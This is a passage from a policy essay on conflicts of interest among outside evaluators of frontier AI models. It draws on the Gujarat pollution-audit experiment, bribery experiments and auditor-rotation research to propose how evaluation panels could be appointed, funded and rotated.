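OpenAI picked its four assessors, and Anthropic picked Accenture and METR. Because developers can pick their evaluators, they have some influence even over those they have not yet hired. For example, a small start-up hoping for its first contract with a leading developer might soften a report about another company's model to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

A developer can also get a favourable panel without pressuring anyone. Suppose ten qualified evaluators would all report honestly on a model, but they differ in strictness and only three would clear it. A developer that knows how strict each one is can appoint those three and receive a unanimous clearance. If the panel were drawn at random, all three members would clear the model only once in 120 draws, and at least two would clear it about 18% of the time. Investigators would find nothing wrong in interviews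 or bank records, because the three evaluators have nothing to hide, and the only sign would be in the list of evaluators the developer did not invite.

### Shares and offers to buy the evaluator

The start-up Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The Information later reported that in the summer an OpenAI executive had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Sam Altman joined the discussions. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays that report, adds that the companies did not reach a deal. In November OpenAI named Goodfire one of its assessors.

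An offer like this is worth far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee. A hypothetical founder with a tenth of the company would have held a stake worth $125 million at the February valuation and $500 million at the suggested price. Someone who hoped the buyer would return might hesitate to embarrass it. But Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. It would then need to stay on good terms with those customers but would not depend on any one of them.

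Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to the same report. The investment is small, but the inventory should include it because a rival's money could tempt an evaluator to be too harsh. Goodfire's assessment is also meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. Readers might give its findings less weight as an outside verdict for that reason, even if the work is excellent.

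When a developer buys an evaluator, the field loses an independent one, and each sale matters because the field has a few dozen organisations. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a respected security auditor, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*.

Shares can also create a conflict of interest without a developer arranging it. Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, and says that any gains would help it do more work when that work matters most. Evaluators' staff may hold shares from earlier jobs at a developer, so the appointing body needs to ask each person about their holdings.

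### The next job

An evaluator's employees might want to work at the company they are testing, partly because it pays well. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed several economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for AI companies. American professors in these fields have median salaries between $80,000 and $124,000, he wrote, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thought access might tempt people even more than money, since outsiders cannot see much of the important work.

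An evaluator who hopes for such a job may go easier on the developer even if it has promised her nothing. A promise may leave no trace until she takes the job, months after the report. The appointing body could ask members to declare any job discussions with developers, though it would be relying on their honesty.

Evaluators also hire people from AI developers. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she argues that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research well enough to judge the companies' arguments, so it has to compete with those companies for staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*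 reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would make this shortage worse.

### Reputation and lawyers

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A developer could cause this by privately telling other companies that the evaluator is careless or leaks secrets, and the evaluator might never learn why those companies wouldn't hire it.

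Legal threats work best against small organisations. Suppose a nonprofit with an annual budget of $12 million publishes a finding, and the developer claims that one paragraph broke their confidentiality agreement. Defending the case would cost $2 million, a sixth of the budget. Even if the claim is weak, the directors could still withdraw the paragraph. If all members of the panel signed the same agreement, they would see that the same could happen to them. The inventory should therefore record what damages each contract allows and who would pay for a defence.

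### What evaluators and developers reply

Evaluators can argue that their reputation restrains them. Nobody would pay for a verdict from an organisation known to sell favourable ones, and an evaluator caught in one lie could lose every client. This is a serious deterrent for a firm like Accenture, whose other business is worth far more than one evaluation contract. It is weaker when a lie is unlikely to come out, or when most of an evaluator's clients would prefer a lenient evaluator. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the developers' favour.

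Separating teams is another defence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer it came from, and they refer to it by a codename. METR introduced these measures mainly to prevent leaks, but they could also make it harder for a colleague who worries about funding to interfere with a report. Accenture could similarly keep Faculty's evaluators apart from the consultants who sell Claude. The drawback is that fewer colleagues would be able to notice if somebody softened a finding.

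Developers have good reasons to deal only with people they trust, because opening their systems to strangers would be a large risk. Anthropic told its staff to keep model architectures from METR because of the risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal. An evaluator that no developer trusts would get very little access. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report*, including a "silent exit option" for participants.

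METR's record suggests that an evaluator can keep this trust and still publish criticism. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. Seven months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. In October, METR and Redwood Research also published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring, less than a month before OpenAI named METR as an assessor.

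These examples are encouraging, although a developer has its own reasons to want to find gaps in its monitoring. After a deep investigation at Anthropic, METR also published an estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. A harder test would be a finding that forced a developer to postpone a profitable launch.

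### A worked example with three evaluators

Suppose a developer's new system needs clearance from two of three hypothetical evaluators. Northgate is the evaluation unit of a large consultancy, Larkfield is a nonprofit and Prism is a start-up. In the table, access dependence means the share of an evaluator's planned work for next year that needs the developer's unreleased models.

| Evaluator | Revenue share from the developer | Access dependence | Equity | Shared funders |
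|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 40% of the unit's revenue; 3% of the consultancy's | 70% | None | None |
| Larkfield | 0% | 80% | Two staff own shares in the developer | A wealthy family gives 25% of its budget |
| Prism | 15% | 60% | The developer owns 2% of Prism | The same family owns 20% of Prism |

Larkfield takes no money from the developer, but it depends on the developer's models more than either of the others. Someone who looked only at revenue would worry about Northgate and trust Larkfield. To compare the columns, the appointing body can count how many members each source of pressure could seriously hurt. It might treat a loss of 20% of an evaluator's revenue or planned work as serious, and count anyone who owns at least 20% of an evaluator as able to cause such a loss, though the exact threshold is a matter of judgement.

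By this count, the developer's payments give it leverage over only Northgate. The family has leverage over Larkfield and Prism, and two votes are enough to clear the system. If the family also owned a large stake in the developer, it would have a motive and the means to influence the verdict.

The panel's consultancy, charity and start-up have different sources of income, but all three depend on the developer for access. The developer could tell them on the same afternoon that it was "reviewing" its programme of outside testing and would decide after the launch whom to keep. Each evaluator could work out what that meant for its plans without speaking to the others, and no money would change hands. Because one decision by the developer could threaten most of their work, adding members with the same dependence would give little protection, as the earlier calculations for a common weakness showed.

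Replacing Prism with a start-up that has no tie to the family would reduce the family's hold to one member, but it would not fix the access problem. A better replacement might be a university laboratory that needs the developer's models for only 10% of its work, or an institute whose access the developer cannot withdraw. The other two members could still clear the system without the new member's agreement, so the panel would need two such members or a rule requiring all three to agree.

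OpenAI's four real assessors similarly all need its permission to study its unreleased models, even though METR depends on donations and Goodfire has investors. METR and Goodfire also have a weaker link through Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He is one of Goodfire's investors, and Schmidt Sciences, which he founded with his wife, is one of METR's donors. METR has many other donors, so he probably has little influence over it, and nothing suggests he has tried to use the connection.

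An inventory also goes out of date quickly. If an appointing body had completed one for Goodfire in the spring of 2026, it would have listed the company's new investors but not the largest item, a possible sale to OpenAI for $5 billion, which came up only that summer.

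## Choosing who appoints and pays the evaluators

Developers choose most of their outside evaluators and pay many of them. The best evidence on what happens when somebody else does both comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who picked and paid the auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

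### How Gujarat's plants got clean reports

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

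But plants could shop around for an auditor. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. The average payment that plants reported was 24,000 rupees, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors were presumably making up readings instead of taking them. Auditors also attracted customers by being known as lenient.

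The researchers checked how false the reports were by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The table shows the results for particles in chimney smoke at plants under the old system.

| Reading compared with the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
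| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors put nearly three-quarters of their readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The independent measurements did not cluster there, so plants cleaning up only as much as the law required can't explain the pattern. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

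### What changed when plants lost the choice

The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- College engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These were the back-checks.
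- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. Since the firms were the same, this suggests that the terms of the work made the difference. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors under the new system still put 39% of their smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

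Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, which falls by nearly half if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

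Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. It offers some weaker evidence on three of them:

- Pay for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other plants, though something else could have changed at the start of that year.
- Back-checks may have helped by themselves. After engineers rechecked a client's readings, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks.
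- Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. An auditor whom nobody checked could have pocketed the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment or for payment from a central fund. Duflo and her colleagues think that the parts of the reform depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, so random assignment needs back-checks. If plants can choose their auditors, back-checks do little, because lenient auditors still win the most business. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements will be tempted to skip them, no matter who appointed the auditor.

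### How much of this applies to AI

Each plant had only one auditor, so the experiment did not test whether several would collude. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers note that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

The stakes were also small. These plants had less than about $2 million in capital, and an audit cost less than $1,000. In the earlier hypothetical launch, suppressing one finding was worth $900 million to the developer. Rules that stop a plant from buying a clean report for a few hundred dollars might not stop a bribe thousands of times larger.

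Pollution is also easier to check than a model's behavior. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney, but two honest AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model deceived anyone. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could therefore penalize an evaluator who noticed something new.

About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the data suggest that these included some of the dirtiest plants under the old system. If AI evaluation is voluntary, the developer with the most to hide can likewise refuse it. It can also admit evaluators it did not choose and then obstruct their work, which requires weeks of its staff's time and the use of its computers.

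Gujarat's old audit system may offer the lesson that applies best to AI. Its auditors were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their certificates for lying, yet false reports were common because the plants still chose and paid them. An AI scheme that licenses evaluators but lets developers choose them would resemble that system more than the one that replaced it.

### Who could appoint and pay instead

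Letting developers choose their evaluators has advantages. Developers know what kind of specialist a new model needs, and an evaluator they already trust can start quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an approach in which developers set the timing and depth of outside assessments to produce the most useful results, given the model, its risks and the assessor's qualifications. But a developer with that freedom can also avoid any evaluator likely to find a serious fault.

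Several proposals would have the state license private evaluators, often called independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas competing private verifiers could keep their standards current. But developers would typically still choose and pay their verifier, and verifiers might compete by being lenient. The state could withdraw a verifier's licence for a false report, but only after finding out that the report was false.

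With a pooled fund, developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. The paper compares the plan with the origins of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

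Their contribution rate may be too low to pay for embedded evaluation. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture, although that money is also meant to build up capacity. A fund could also compromise every evaluator at once, because they would all depend on it. If five developers controlled its board, all five might prefer lenient evaluators, because each would know that its own model would soon be evaluated. A company could threaten to stop paying after a critical report. Contributions should therefore follow a formula fixed for several years, and no developer should have a vote on individual appointments.

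A public body could pay evaluators from taxes or a compulsory levy, which would make it harder for developers to cut off the money. With the right legal powers, it could also compel developers to give evaluators access. Britain's AI Security Institute had no guaranteed access when Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. But public control creates a political risk, because a government might want its own country's companies to win, use the model in its armed forces, or hold a grudge against the developer's chief executive. A powerful central appointer can also abuse its position, as AIBA's executive director did.

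AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that must pay for the damage a model causes would want an honest assessment before setting a premium, and it could choose the evaluators itself. Unlike a fee-earning verifier, it would lose money by overlooking a fault. But a developer could look for an insurer that asked fewer questions, and an insurer eager for premiums might not take rare disasters seriously enough.

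Insurance also works badly for losses larger than the insurer can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its insurer has $5 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. A $20 million annual premium would look profitable, even though it covers just 4% of the expected damage. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers but warn that AI risks can be systemic and global, and that it would take strong liability laws to give developers a reason to insure. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

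The table compares the five arrangements. Some details would depend on how each was set up.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who can dismiss it | Main new conflict | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | The developer | The developer | Evaluators need to please the company they judge | Frontier Model Forum, for developers' control over timing and depth |
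| Pooled industry fund | The fund | The fund | All evaluators depend on one payer, which developers may influence | Koivula and Tlaie; Anthropic, for the long term |
| Public body | The public body | The public body, perhaps under pressure from ministers | Political interests in the verdict | Anthropic, which named government funding as an alternative to pooled funding |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurer | Insurers want customers and cannot pay for the largest disasters | AI Frontiers |
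| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer by switching, or the state by withdrawing the licence | Verifiers compete to be lenient | Hadfield, Ball and Fathom |

A pooled fund with compulsory contributions, combined with a public power to compel access, would come closest to the Gujarat package. Insurers could still commission their own evaluations. Nobody has tested this combination on AI developers, and it would need legislation that no American state has yet passed.

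### What current rules require

California's governor signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, does not depend on the company it assesses for operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The company may pay the organisation at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

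This rules out a bonus for a favourable report. But a developer can still give next year's contract to a more lenient organisation, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Each organisation must tell the state every year about funding changes that bear on its independence, so officials could learn of a new donor or client, though perhaps months after a report.

Developers do not have to use the scheme. According to AI Frontiers, an earlier version of the bill would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the scheme's standards is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it does not settle the case.

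The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can hack into a network would probably fall outside this definition. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules:

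- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie to the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who held a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

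An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this restriction, so an evaluator could begin job talks with the developer within days of finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own profession's independence standards instead of these rules. This exemption matters because large accounting firms such as PwC and Deloitte have business alliances with AI developers.

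Illinois went further in July, when the governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty starts in 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor therefore does not necessarily decide whether a model is safe.

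Under Illinois law, the developer still hires the auditor. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue.

Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, sets out when independent assessment is required. In the United States, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers criticises this and other schemes for letting developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully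 protect them.

Neither Californian law deals with collusion among several evaluators. California could withdraw recognition from each organisation that misled the public, but neither law stops every member of a panel from having the same donor or requires members to disclose contacts with each other. In Illinois a developer can comply by hiring a single auditor. An appointing body that wants a panel whose members can check one another will have to write its own rules on shared donors and disclosure of contacts.

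### Composing a panel

The appointing body should start with a list of qualified organisations, drawn up before any particular launch. It can sort them by subject, such as biology, computer security or deceptive behaviour, so that a random draw produces a panel with the right skills. Security checks should also happen at this stage, because otherwise a developer could reject whoever is drawn by saying there is no time to vet them.

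When a developer needs an evaluation, the appointing body uses the inventory of pressures described earlier to remove organisations with serious conflicts from the draw. The developer may object to an organisation before the draw, but it should have to give a reason, because otherwise it would probably exclude the strictest evaluators. The appointing body should decide whether to uphold the objection.

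The body then draws the panel by lot. This prevents the developer from picking the most lenient evaluators and gives organisations less reason to build a reputation for leniency. The draw must be hard to rig, unlike AIBA's assignment of judges. The body could publish a numbered list of eligible organisations and announce a rule that converts the winning numbers of a future state lottery into a panel. Anyone could then check the result.

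A simple draw can still produce a panel with a shared weakness. Suppose nine organisations remain after screening, and four of them get much of their money from the same foundation. Of the 84 possible panels of three, 34 (about 40%) include at least two of those four, which would give the foundation leverage over a majority of the panel. To avoid this, the body can draw one member at a time and, after drawing an organisation with a major funder, exclude any others that rely on that funder.

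Dependence on the developer for access is harder to screen out, because it may affect every organisation in the pool. Before the draw, the developer should therefore sign an agreement to give whichever organisations are drawn the same access for a fixed period. A voluntary scheme can make this a condition of taking part, but only a law can bind a developer that refuses to join.

The body should also fix the pay before work begins, at a level that covers an honest evaluation. Developers or other funders can put the money into an account that only the appointing body controls, so that they cannot withhold the last instalment to get the report changed. The budget has to include computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free.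 A central fund could buy such credits at the normal price, so that evaluators would not owe the developer a favour.

Under a fixed fee, an evaluator earns more per day by stopping early. If a worrying result needs another three weeks of testing, there must be money to pay for it. The contract can set a daily rate in advance and let the appointing body approve the extra time without asking the developer. The rate should be the same whether the extra work confirms the problem or rules it out.

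Finally, the developer should not be able to dismiss a member. Only the appointing body should have that power, and only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a leak or an undisclosed conflict of interest. It should explain its decision in writing, draw the replacement by lot and give the new member all the findings so far. Otherwise a dismissal could keep a damaging result from being reported.

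The developer also needs protection, because an evaluator that cannot be dismissed could demand money to leave out a fault or threaten to invent one. A fixed fee stops the evaluator from openly raising its price, and the developer should be able to complain to the appointing body or ask for a second team to repeat the disputed test.

These steps make it harder for a developer to arrange a favourable panel before the evaluation starts, but it can still approach the members once it knows who they are. Tirole's condition applies then too, since a large enough bribe can exceed any reward for honesty. The panel therefore also needs back-checks and some protection for members who report an offer.

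### When there are too few evaluators

Perhaps the most serious objection to this procedure is that there may be too few evaluators to draw from. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. A worldwide total of a few dozen shrinks quickly once the appointing body needs, for example, experts on biological weapons who have passed security checks and have no large contract with the developer. If only three organisations qualify for three places, the draw will select all of them.

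A small pool also brings back the problem of repeated dealings between developers and evaluators. If a panel of three comes from a pool of four, each organisation serves on 75% of panels, so a developer has good reason to cultivate all four. With a pool of 12, each serves on only 25%.

Much of the procedure still works with a small pool of evaluators, though. The Gujarat researchers used a lottery, but leniency became worthless to auditors because the plants no longer chose them, not because the choice was random. An appointing body that picks the only three suitable organisations can still pay them centrally, guarantee their access and protect them from dismissal. If only two are suitable, it can draw lots to decide which runs a test and which repeats it.

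The appointing body can also draw individuals instead of organisations. A university may have two suitable biologists but no evaluation unit, and the appointing body could hire them for a month alongside specialists from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise. A consortium helps prevent collusion only if its members keep separate notes and can publish separate conclusions. If the lead organisation edits everyone's findings into one report, corrupting the lead may be enough to corrupt the whole report.

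If only one organisation in the world can do a particular test, the appointing body has to use it, but can also appoint a second evaluator from a neighbouring field to watch the work and read the logs. For example, a computer security expert observing a biology evaluation may not know which laboratory steps are dangerous, but could notice that the biologists ran 40 tests and reported 38.

Better terms could attract more organisations. In Gujarat more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well. But those auditors already had the skills, whereas even METR, which has plenty of money, has struggled to hire. A larger pool of evaluators will probably take years to build. Lowering the entry standard to build it faster would add evaluators who miss dangers through lack of skill rather than corruption.

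Duflo and her colleagues point out that a small market has one advantage, since an auditor with few competitors has more reason to protect its reputation. Writing a few years after the financial crisis, they add that recent American experience suggests concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

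## Rotating evaluators

A lottery stops a developer from choosing lenient evaluators, but if the selected evaluators stay for years, the developer has time to start colluding with them. Rotation replaces evaluators on a schedule to prevent this. Its main drawback is that departing evaluators take some knowledge of the developer's systems with them.

### Why bribery depends on future dealings

No court will enforce a bribe, so the developer can refuse to pay after the evaluator softens its report, and an evaluator that is paid first can keep the money and report honestly. Each therefore has to rely on the other wanting to do business again.

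Suppose a softened report is worth $10 million to a developer at every launch, and an evaluator wants $4 million for it, payable afterwards. A developer that doesn't pay saves $4 million once but never gets another softened report from that evaluator. Let *G* be the developer's gain, *b* the bribe and *n* the average number of future launches at which the two will meet. The developer does better by paying if

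*n* × (*G* − *b*) ≥ *b*

Suppose the developer expects five more launches on average but doesn't know which will be its last. With a permanent evaluator, *n* is 5 and their future dealings are worth 5 × $6 million, or $30 million, so the developer pays the $4 million. If the evaluator has only a one-in-ten chance of serving at each launch, *n* is 0.5 and those dealings are worth $3 million. The developer would then do better to keep the money, and an evaluator who realised this would turn the offer down.

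Without rotation in this example, the evaluator can trust the developer to pay a bribe of up to 83% of the gain. Rotation lowers that limit to 33%, but bribes below it still work. If every launch were worth $900 million, as in the earlier hypothetical case, the lower limit would be about $300 million.

A known end date has a similar effect. At the evaluator's last launch *n* is zero, so it has no reason to believe a promise of later payment. If both sides expect the bargain to fail then, they also have less to lose by breaking it at the launch before, and so on back to the first. But the developer can get around this by paying in advance and hoping the evaluator stays loyal, or by offering a job that starts when the evaluator's term ends.

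### Abbink's bribery experiment

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn. The study appeared as *Staff Rotation* (1999) and later in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to another playing an official. If the official refused, the firm lost 2 talers. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount offered, with a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention bribery.

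An official who accepted a bribe of 6 talers finished the round with 54 talers if they decided honestly and 48 if they returned the favour. An official who cared only about money would therefore return the favour only in the hope of more bribes later.

Abbink compared 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who stayed together throughout, with 54 people who got a random partner each round.

| | Same partner | Random partner each round |
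|---|---|---|
| Average offer, counting no offer as zero | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official made the harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

With random partners, offers fell by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Firms offered nothing in two-thirds of rounds, and officials who did get an offer were less likely to reciprocate.

These results may overstate how much rotation could help with AI evaluators. The computer drew each firm's partner from only three officials, but participants didn't know this and could not recognise anyone they met again. A developer would recognise a returning evaluator, so a pool of three real organisations would probably give much less protection. Abbink also left out the costs of rotation, such as training. He acknowledges that bribery can occur without repeated dealings, citing the choice of Olympic host cities.

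Later experiments mostly had similar results. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. Bühren also found that German participants playing firms bribed less often and offered smaller amounts. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Under rotation, just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

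### Changing the partner or the firm

Financial auditing has used two kinds of rotation for decades. In partner rotation, the accounting firm stays the same but a different senior accountant leads the audit. In firm rotation, the audited company has to hire a different accounting firm.

The United States has limited how long an audit partner can serve the same client since 1978. The limit was seven years until 2002, when it was cut to five after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In 2011, the American audit regulator raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms as well, but most of the 684 comment letters it received opposed the idea, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*).

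The European Union requires both audit firms and lead audit partners to rotate at listed companies, banks and insurers. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) describes the rules. A firm may audit a company for up to ten years and must then stay away for four. Member states can extend the ten years to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Lead partners may stay for up to seven years and must then stay away for three, and other senior audit staff must rotate gradually.

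The evidence for partner rotation is weak. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used the American regulator's data on public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit hours rose after a change and fees fell, though both later reversed. Audit firms had incoming partners "shadow" the audit before taking over, which suggests that they expected a sudden change to cause problems.

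Changing the audit firm seems to affect what auditors look at more than changing the partner does. Federsel examined 6,103 annual audit reports from 29 European countries, in which auditors had to list the matters that most needed their attention. The lists changed considerably when a new firm arrived and only slightly when a new partner did. The effect appeared only in the year of the change. A different list isn't necessarily better, though, and Federsel cites an Italian study by Horton and colleagues in which only partner rotation improved audits.

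Florio reviewed 128 studies of both kinds of rotation. Of these, 43 found it beneficial, 41 found it harmful, 33 were neutral and 11 had mixed results. Studies of firm rotation were more favourable in countries that had tried it, such as Italy. But audits in South Korea and Indonesia got worse under firm rotation and improved after those countries abolished it. Many of the negative American studies measured how long companies had kept their auditors, because the United States has never required firms to rotate. A company may keep an auditor because the auditor does good work, so these studies don't show what would happen if the law forced a change.

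More recent evidence on the European reform is also mixed. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, which found that audits were better after the reform, but also that longer relationships between auditors and clients were associated with better audits. The reform changed several other rules too, so rotation may not have caused the improvement. An earlier study by Willekens and colleagues, quoted by Audit Analytics, suggests that the reform raised audit costs and the market share of firms outside the four largest.

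Most of this research measures the quality of audits, which depends on skill as well as honesty. A new auditor could be harder to corrupt and still miss more errors while learning the business. Only 12 of Florio's studies dealt mainly with auditors' independence, and their results were favourable overall. A body that appoints AI evaluators cannot learn from any of this work how much rotation would reduce bribery.

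### Whom to rotate in AI evaluation

Replacing the lead evaluator removes someone who may have befriended the developer's managers, and the team loses little expertise because its other members still know the systems. But it doesn't reduce the pressure on the evaluating organisation. If METR changed the head of its team at Anthropic, METR would still need Anthropic's permission to study Anthropic's models.

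Replacing part of the team also brings in new people who could notice what their colleagues have left out. But they will have the same employer and perhaps the same bad habits. New York's police squads drew newcomers into corruption one at a time, and an evaluation team could do the same.

Only a change of organisation removes the relationship between the evaluator's managers and the developer. It is also the most expensive option, and the newcomer may have less freedom than the organisation it replaces. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms while they learn how its models work. Reuters reports that METR can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions. Replacing METR with a newcomer on those terms would weaken the panel, so access and publication rights should pass to whoever takes over the seat.

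### Pool size and learning time

When the pool is small, the same evaluators soon return, even if the appointing body draws them by lot. The table shows the chances of this for a panel of two.

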